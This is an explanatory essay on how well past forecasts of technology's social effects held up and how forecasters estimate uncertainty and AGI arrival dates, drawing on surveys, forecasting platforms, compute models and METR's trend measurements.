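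Wells was right that suburbs would grow. According to the US Census Bureau, 7 percent of Americans lived in suburbs in 1910 and 50 percent in 2000. But he expected people to commute too far. Exeter is still more than two hours from London by train, and very few people make that journey every day. His mechanism applied to a range of travel speeds, so it still worked even though he overestimated how fast commuters would travel.

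Wells predicted the layout of cities better than he predicted politics. He expected democratic governments to fail and a class of engineers and other scientifically trained people to take over. Such people did gain influence in the twentieth century, but they did not replace elected governments as a ruling class. Faster transport makes it easier to live far from work, and many households can respond separately. A change of regime, however, depends on conflict between organised groups, and the speed of travel is little help in predicting who will win.

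Wells is also an exception to Wise's pattern, because one of his worst errors was about a technology. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, he doubted that flight would ever be "a serious modification of transport and communication". In 2007, Paul Crabtree judged about 80 percent of the book's dozens of predictions at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. That standard includes near misses such as the suburb forecast, which was right about the direction but not the distance.

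### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool looked for forecasts more systematically. His *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) covers 186 predictions over 65 years. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, borrowed his method and describe how he sorted predictions into four types:

- People will use the telephone in a certain way.
- People will use it in a certain way, and society will change as a result.
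- Wide use of the telephone will change society, with no particular use specified.
- Other claims.

The second type sets out a causal chain, and a reader can check each step. When the third type fails, nobody can tell which step was wrong because it states only the final outcome.

Pool concluded that some forecasts were "done well and some were done badly". Book and Frontani report no overall success rate from his study, but they do report that the best forecasters considered the market and the technology together, and that few forecasters analysed the market at all. Alexander Graham Bell was one who did. In an 1878 letter to investors, he planned a business as well as a device, describing wires running from a central office to homes, shops and factories. The forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from its developers or the police.

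Market analysis could also mislead. Elon University's history of the telephone quotes William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, as saying in 1878 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British, who had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". Preece's economics made sense, and Britain did adopt the telephone more slowly than the United States. If he meant the argument to hold for long, his mistake was to assume that Britain would always have cheap servants and errand boys.

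John J. Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, forecast technology better than its social effects. In 1891 he called telephony without wires "one of the interesting possibilities", and he was right. He also expected a world telephone system to require a common language and to "join all the people of the earth into one brotherhood". The system now exists, but two world wars between countries connected by telegraph and telephone count heavily against his assumption that hostility came from being unable to talk.

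Many other social forecasts are still hard to grade. Elon University lists some that Pool recorded, including that the telephone would help criminals, help the police, draw people out of cities and reduce loneliness. Some claims about its effects seem contradictory but could both be true. The writer Graham Rayman notes that as early as 1902 experts on cities credited the telephone with making skyscrapers possible, because people on high floors could do business without coming down, while others thought it made a central location less important. The telephone could have concentrated offices and dispersed homes at the same time.

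Grading such claims requires knowing what American cities would have looked like without the telephone. The sociologist Claude Fischer studied how Americans used it in its first decades and, as Rayman reports, concluded in 1992 that nobody could prove any of the large predicted changes had occurred. In Fischer's view, the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life", and people used it to pursue the lives they already had. Pool wrote that "aft-casts" are "almost as hard as forecasts", as quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. This makes social forecasts harder to check than forecasts that a device, such as the wireless telephone, will exist. People still disputed a century later whether the telephone had reduced loneliness.

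Internet forecasters made the same problem worse with vague wording. Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995 and did not try to grade them, because most were impossible to measure.

### Why electricity changed factories so late

Sometimes a technology has the effect people hoped for, but only after most of them would have given up waiting. The economist Paul David made electrification the standard example in a 1990 paper, when computers had not yet raised measured productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a later essay, gives some of his figures. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, productivity gains began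 only after the motors' share reached half, around 1920.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their buildings were designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that this gained them almost nothing. The gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so architects could design light single-storey buildings and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. But a firm with a serviceable old factory had little reason to knock it down, and engineers and managers had to learn the new layout.

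A forecaster who predicted in 1885 that electricity would transform manufacturing by 1900 would have been wrong about the date, but less wrong than someone who looked at the factories of 1900 and concluded that electricity didn't matter there. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David argued that the path from one technical system to the next also depends on accidents and earlier choices, so forecasters cannot assume the same delay for another technology. Some economists doubted that computers were similar enough to electricity for the comparison to hold, and David later answered them with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. The history of electricity does not settle whether AI will spread as slowly.

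### Three kinds of error

These cases suggest three ways to get a social forecast wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

Forecasters can predict the right effect but get the timing wrong. In 1912 the writer S. C. Gilfillan predicted "the home theatre of 1930", with millions of people watching the same performance at home. Most American households didn't have a television until the mid-1950s, about 25 years later than he predicted. Keynes thought that farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the human effort they then required "in our own lifetimes". Rich countries reached that point decades after he died in 1946. To avoid this error, a forecaster can list what people would have to replace or learn before the effect could appear, and ask how long each change usually takes. For electricity, the slowest change was replacing factory buildings.

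Forecasters may also identify the right cause but misjudge how people will respond to it, as Keynes did with leisure and Carty with world peace. Extending a trend can produce the same mistake. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, a review from the EU's security research institute, cites a 1983 article on the future of marriage. The article warned that if married American women aged 25 to 44 kept joining the paid workforce at the 1960–1980 pace, their participation rate would match the 97.1 percent rate of married men within fifteen years. In 2000, the rate for all American women aged 25 to 54 was about 77 percent. Unlike output per head, which can grow for a century without hitting a limit, a participation rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and the women still outside paid work may have had stronger reasons to stay there. Forecasters can guard against this mistake by asking who has to act, what those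 people would have to give up, and what else they could do with the same opportunity.

Finally, there are effects that no forecaster mentioned. Chlorofluorocarbons, one of the cases in Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, came into use around 1930 as non-toxic, non-flammable refrigerants. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Black explained in 1971 that because the results of science are new, the knowledge needed to anticipate their effects often does not exist yet. Forecasters can also miss an effect because of their assumptions. Keynes mentioned wives who found housework dull, but not that most married women would one day have paid jobs. That change affected how households divide work and leisure more than any shortening of the working week did.

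The claim that nobody named an effect in advance is strong, because a single obscure pamphlet can refute it. Andrews separates unanticipated effects from unintended ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller may expect it to cause drowsiness without intending that effect. Black describes how, in early American industry, the law protected people downstream from a new mill dam but did nothing about squalid conditions for the mill's workers. That gap in the law does not show that nobody foresaw the squalor. Forecasters cannot list effects that nobody can yet conceive of, but they can leave some probability for outcomes outside their list.

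We can't tell from these cases how common each error is. Keynes, Wells and the telephone are famous because later writers found them instructive, while forecasts that were roughly right or wrong in uninteresting ways are rarely written about. Some of the best-known blunders may not be real. Histories of the telephone often quote a Western Union committee that dismissed Bell's invention as "hardly more than a toy", but Elon University notes that some people believe the report is apocryphal. Pool and Wise collected predictions in bulk, which is better, but they could include only those that had been published and preserved. Wise's result is a reason to give a predicted social effect a lower probability than the technology behind it, but we can't work out from the famous cases how much lower.

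## Why uncertainty grows from one order of effect to the next

In Wise's comparison, predictions about a technology's effects failed more often than predictions about the technology itself. Forecasters should be less confident about an effect than about the step before it, especially when the effect doesn't follow closely from that step. They can calculate how much less confident to be by giving each step a probability.

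### The office-work chain in numbers

With dates added, the office-work example becomes a chain of three events. All the probabilities are invented.

- A: AI does most remote office work by 2040. The probability is 60 percent.
- B: Employees' pay falls below 40 percent of national income by 2050. The probability is 50 percent if A happens and 10 percent if it does not.
- C: Wage taxes shrink to a minor source of government revenue by 2060. The probability is 60 percent if B happens and 15 percent if it does not.

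B can happen with or without A, and C with or without B, so each probability is a sum of two parts:

P(B) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(C) = 0.34 × 0.6 + 0.66 × 0.15 = 0.303

The full story, in which A, B and C all happen, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. The rest of C's probability comes from futures in which A or B does not happen but governments move away from wage taxes anyway, perhaps because the workforce is ageing. A detailed story can never be more probable than its ending alone. People often judge it to be more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

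Suppose it is 2040 and A has happened. The probability of B rises from 34 to 50 percent, but the probability of C rises only from 30.3 to 37.5 percent.

| Event | Before anyone knows about A | If A happens | If A does not happen | Influence of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 34% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| C | 30.3% | 37.5% | 19.5% | 18 points |

The influence of A on C is the product of the two links. A changes the probability of B by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, B changes the probability of C by 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, and 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. (The full story also has a probability of 0.18, but that is a coincidence.)

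The forecaster is still slightly more sure about C than about A. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event the probability *p* can expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for A and 0.21 for C. But knowing about AI helps less with each step along the chain. Someone who knew in advance whether A would happen could expect a Brier score 17 percent lower on B and less than 4 percent lower on C. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will take over office work would therefore add little to a forecast of the tax system in 2060.

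Multiplying the links is correct only if A affects C through B alone. Governments might instead start reforming taxes as soon as they see AI doing office work, before pay has fallen. If that raised the probability of C from 15 to 30 percent in futures with A but without B, A's influence on C would be 0.255 instead of 0.18.

In longer chains, the strength of the links matters more than their number. Five links of strength 0.4 give an overall influence of 0.01, while five of strength 0.9 give 0.59. Forecasters can only estimate these strengths, and the errors in their estimates compound along the chain. If each of the two links in the example could be 0.2 higher or lower, the influence of A on C could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.39.

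### How people respond

The links in this example are weak mainly because they depend on people's choices. Employees who see AI taking over office work have years to retrain, strike, buy shares in AI companies or vote for a party that promises to protect wages. Sarma and colleagues write that labour opposition, regulation and campaigns for a pause could slow the use of AI, while commercial and geopolitical rivalry could speed it up.

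Understanding a situation correctly is not enough to predict the response to it. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked their forecasters whether nuclear deterrence was fragile. The researchers point out that even if it was, governments might have either built their own nuclear weapons or supported disarmament, which would have opposite effects on the number of nuclear powers.

One cause can have two opposing effects. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that AGI could raise companies' expected profits but also the interest rates that investors use to discount future profits. A hypothetical company that earns $100 million a year forever is worth $2.5 billion at a discount rate of 4 percent. If AGI doubled its profits and the rate rose to 6 percent, it would be worth $3.3 billion, but at 10 percent it would be worth only $2 billion. A forecaster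 could be right about the profits and still not know whether the share price would rise or fall.

Small errors matter more when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose AI lowers employees' share of income by ten percentage points because it replaces workers, and raises it by nine because it creates demand for tasks that only people can do. If each estimate could be wrong by two points, the net result could be anything from a fall of five points to a rise of three.

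### Forecasts that change what they describe

A published forecast can also change the behaviour it describes, because people respond to it. This is called reflexivity. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent and may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is an example of a forecast that helped make itself true. The US semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s, and companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

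Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that employees' share of income would have a 70 percent chance of falling below 40 percent if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a probability *p* prompts enough new policy to reduce that chance to 0.7 − 0.4*p*. A published forecast of 70 percent would then reduce the chance to 42 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent would be accurate after people had reacted to it, because 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. To find that figure, the forecaster must know how strongly governments respond to forecasts. These reactions also make forecasts harder to grade, since a warning looks mistaken if people act on it in time to prevent the outcome.

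### Small differences and compounding

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that in some systems a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later. Better measurement helps little in such systems. If an error doubles every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

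Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives this sensitivity as one reason to doubt that anyone can predict the far future, but does not claim to know that societies are this sensitive. Tetlock once blamed such "butterfly dynamics" for the accuracy of expert political forecasts falling towards chance within five years. Tarsney replies that this may be too pessimistic, since the experts in Tetlock's data still did significantly better than chance.

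Single events can matter a great deal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, persuaded him not to fire a nuclear torpedo. A forecaster in 1950 could have given some probability to a nuclear war in the following decades, but could not have known that it might depend on an argument aboard one submarine.

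Steady growth also turns small differences in growth rate into large differences in size, even though it is not chaotic. The table shows how many times larger an economy becomes at four growth rates.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 3% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 19 |
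| 4% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 50 |

If two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 4 percent a year and the other at 1 percent, the faster one will be about a third larger after ten years and almost 19 times as large after a century. A disagreement about growth rates therefore matters far more to a forecast for 2125 than to a budget for 2035. The forecaster has to choose a growth rate before asking what governments will tax or what people will want.

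Risks compound too, so a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 63 percent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe the common mistakes of adding the yearly risks, which gives 100 percent, and averaging them, which gives 1 percent. Small changes in the yearly figure also have large effects. A risk of 0.1 percent a year becomes about 10 percent over a century, and 2 percent a year becomes 87 percent.

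The result also depends on how sure the forecaster is of the yearly risk. Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the risk over the century is either about 10 percent or about 85 percent, which averages only 47 percent. Someone who is unsure of a constant yearly risk should therefore calculate the risk over the century for each possible value and average the results, instead of compounding the average yearly risk.

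### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that there was a logical reason why nobody could predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
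3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, using an AI to make the forecasts would not avoid the problem, because the AI could not predict its own discoveries.

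Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this does not prove that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they cannot know the answers they don't know, when they may already know every answer in the exam. This is a fair criticism of the logic, but it makes little difference to a forecaster, who only needs to worry about whether unanticipated discoveries will influence history, and the article expects that they will.

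Popper's argument does not rule out forecasting an invention without knowing how it will work. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. In the same way, a forecaster can put the probability of a cure for a disease at 30 percent without knowing what the cure will be.

It is often harder to predict a discovery's effects without knowing its details. The first-order effect usually follows from what people want the technology to do, but later effects can depend on properties of the technology that nobody has yet discovered, as happened when chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the growth of scientific knowledge therefore matters more for later effects.

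Popper accepted that his argument did not rule out every social prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional predictions and unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system, unlike modern society, is isolated from other systems and repeats its movements. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. By these standards, the estimate that wage taxes have a 60 percent chance of shrinking if employees' share of income falls is a legitimate kind of claim. The forecast for 2060 is less secure because it also depends on how likely the conditions are.

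### A century of progress in a decade

Uncertainty depends on more than how far ahead a forecast looks, so a forecast for 2045 may not be much easier than one for 2125. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less, starting soon after AI's total research effort matches that of all human researchers, whenever that happens. They define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

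They start from the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4 percent a year. Adding researchers has diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work, and the easiest ideas run out first. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the speed of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75, so going ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort. Easy ideas would then run out ten times as fast, so effort would also have to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent to keep up the pace. Over ten years, the required increase is

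10^(1/0.75) × 1.4^10 ≈ 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

or roughly 600-fold. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario assumes that it grows fivefold a year after matching human effort, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade.

One objection is that research needs more than thought, since drug trials take time, laboratories cost money, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields need not hold back fast ones such as mathematics and computer science, and that abundant AI labour could design much better experiments. They also raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for these obstacles, which is still far below ten million. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless people agree to slow AI down.

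That conclusion depends heavily on how quickly the returns to research effort diminish. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a model in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. In that model, multiplying effort by ten million makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for easy ideas running out. They admit their case is then no longer clear.

If they are right, the number of years to a date is a poor guide to how hard that date is to forecast. Suppose that AI research effort matches human effort in 2035. By 2045 the world would have technology that it would otherwise have had in 2135, so a forecast for 2045 would have to allow for a century of discoveries. If parity comes in 2080 instead, 2045 may be no harder to predict than dates twenty years ahead have been in the past. A forecaster who doesn't know when parity will come therefore doesn't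 know how much technical change to allow for by a given date.

Human decisions would not speed up to match. For example, US regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the past century while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. In the office-work example, AI might take over the work within months, while tax reform would still have to wait for elections and budgets. Far more technical change could then occur between a technology's arrival and its political effects than in the past, and governments could end up responding to conditions that had already changed.

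### What is easier to foresee

Some features of the distant future are easier to predict than the events leading up to them. Physical limits are the clearest case. Tarsney confidently predicts that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars and fewer than 10^100. Physical limits can also constrain forecasts over a century. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people now use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would exceed that amount in about 35 years. A forecaster who expects the economy to grow that fast for a century must therefore assume it will need far less energy per unit of output or get energy from beyond the Earth. Such limits rule out some futures, but they do not show when growth will slow.

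Some conditions change slowly. Everyone who will be 60 or older in 2085 is already alive, so the size of that group has an upper limit, although medicine and wars will affect how many survive. Tetlock's 25-year study found useful foresight about the spread of nuclear weapons, another slow-moving subject. However, a condition may change slowly only because people have lacked the means to change it faster, and AGI could provide those means.

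An outcome can be likely even when each of the many routes to it is unlikely. Suppose a country could move away from wage taxes by any of five independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of bringing about the change by 2125. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If all five routes depend on the same thing, such as voters accepting higher taxes on consumption, the chance could be much closer to 20 percent.

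Finally, some changes persist once people make them. Tarsney's paper is about longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He measures influence as the office-work calculation does, by how much a choice changes the probability of a later state of the world. He examines the challenge that this influence fades because later events cancel it. Thornley explains in *Summary* that such an event could either destroy what people achieved or produce the same result without their help.

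If the chance of such an event is *r* each year, a proportion (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original influence remains after *t* years. After a century, 90 percent remains if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, 37 percent if it is 1 percent, and less than 1 percent if it is 5 percent. Tarsney considers much longer periods, over which influence lasts only if *r* is far smaller. He compares spending on preventing human extinction with spending on public health. Preventing extinction does more good when *r* is below about 0.0135 percent a year if humanity settles other star systems, or below about 0.0000012 percent, on his cautious assumptions, if it stays on Earth.

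When a change tends to last, its outcome can be easier to predict than its date. Suppose a country that relies on wage taxes has a 2 percent chance each year of abandoning them and, once it has, a 0.1 percent chance each year of going back. The probability that it will not be relying on wage taxes in a hundred years is then 84 percent. But the chance that it first abandons them in any particular decade is at most about 18 percent, so a forecaster could be fairly confident that the country won't rely on wage taxes in 2125 without knowing when it will abandon them.

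This confidence depends on the change being unlikely to reverse, and that likelihood is hard to estimate before the change has happened. A lasting difference may also be unimportant. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the published version of Tarsney's paper, gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. The person who buries it can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years, but it will probably not matter to anyone.

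## Estimating when AGI arrives

Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive mainly by surveying experts, pooling many people's predictions, modeling the computing power AGI would need, or extending a measured trend. Forecasts in use in 2026 range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. They vary this much partly because forecasters define the milestone differently and partly because some forecasts, such as those from a 2023 survey, predate more recent AI developments.

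### Surveys of experts

An early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The survey used the older, easier-to-meet definition of the term.

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, Katja Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, assuming that science continued undisrupted. In the 2022 survey, the 50 percent date was 2060. Most groups of researchers responded at similar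 rates, so the result probably isn't due to enthusiasts replying more often.

The survey's answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI), and others when labour would be fully automated. The median answer was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second milestone also requires economic deployment, but the survey told participants to consider feasibility, not adoption. People may imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same milestone differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

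Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each participant supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers gave AGI a 10, 20 and 90 percent chance of arriving by 2040 (invented figures), the mean would be 40 percent and the median 20 percent.

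More recent surveys tend to ask about nearer and more specific events. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect that AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models, but people who expect fast progress are more likely to join such a company, and many of the staff benefit if others share that expectation.

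Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All accepted that AI might come to improve itself, but they disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

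On platforms such as Metaculus, each question has written criteria for settling it. Participants can revise their answers at any time, so the combined forecast reflects news much sooner than a survey does. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI had moved from about fifty years away to about five by 2025, even for questions whose criteria include robotics.

Those criteria are a weak point because a question has to list tests that outsiders can check, and an AI could pass them all without being able to do most economically valuable work. Participants also read the same news and see each other's forecasts, so a thousand forecasts may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

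Discussion does not reliably bring forecasters' views closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-term questions) debated threats to humanity for four months. Despite incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

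The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions are about nearer dates so that the answers can be scored. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who uses only the panel's median ignores both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

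LEAP's questions can also be hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every software engineer and develops cures for cancer. One reader objected that this summary misreports what the experts answered. Either way, an expert could think the whole scenario unlikely but the software engineering part likely.

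### Models based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential model of this kind. She estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the computation in all of evolution. She then projected when falling prices, larger budgets and better algorithms would make that much computation affordable. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The comparisons give estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude, so the result depended heavily on how much weight she gave each one.

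Newer models rely on measurements of existing AI instead of comparisons with brains. The most detailed is the AI Futures Model, by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. It projects the growth of "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in software) and includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is narrower than AGI. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

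It is hard to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the August 2026 version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates it in three ways and combines the results. One uses the length of the tasks AI can complete, and another uses how much AI speeds up programmers. The third uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on a broad index of AI capability. For the revenue method, the forecasters had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it no longer needed human programmers.

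These forecasts can change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the model came out.

### Extending measured trends

Forecasters who extend a trend have to decide what to measure and what level would count as success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. Between 2019 and 2024, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months. But nobody knows how long the time horizon would have to be for AI to fully automate coding.

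Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, whereas the writer had expected a gap of about four times. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or two and a half years of progress at the seven-month rate. On typical tasks inside AI companies, time horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's.

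Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measure a broader trend in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", and employers may want better.

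The August update from the AI Futures Project includes an extrapolation simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that the speed-up programmers get from AI, minus 1, grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If the speed-up is now *u*, full automation requires *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

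Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives roughly May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
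| Speed-up is 1.7, one researcher's estimate for AI research work as a whole | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| Speed-up is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months (invented) | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Full automation requires 32, the full model's median | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

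The wait is proportional to the doubling time *d* but depends only on the logarithm of the other two inputs, so forecasters can disagree a good deal about what full automation requires and still get similar dates. A low present speed-up matters only when it is very close to 1. If the speed-up is 1.04 and the excess also doubles every ten months, the date moves to early 2034.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because a model released during that period was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff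 survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size and framing and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers to such questions. A steady bias in survey answers would affect the trend less than the level, but a growing bias would make the doubling time look too short.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa examines this using Anthropic's figures on its code output. If coding takes half a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding can only double the pace of research.

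Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast would not hold if there were government action or a voluntary pause. They don't fully trust the larger model either. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, it gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60 and 80 percent to allow for whatever the model had missed.

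### METR's estimate and the November forecasts

Three months later, new evidence changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR's staff had spent more than eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

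METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier models were better than their scores showed, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

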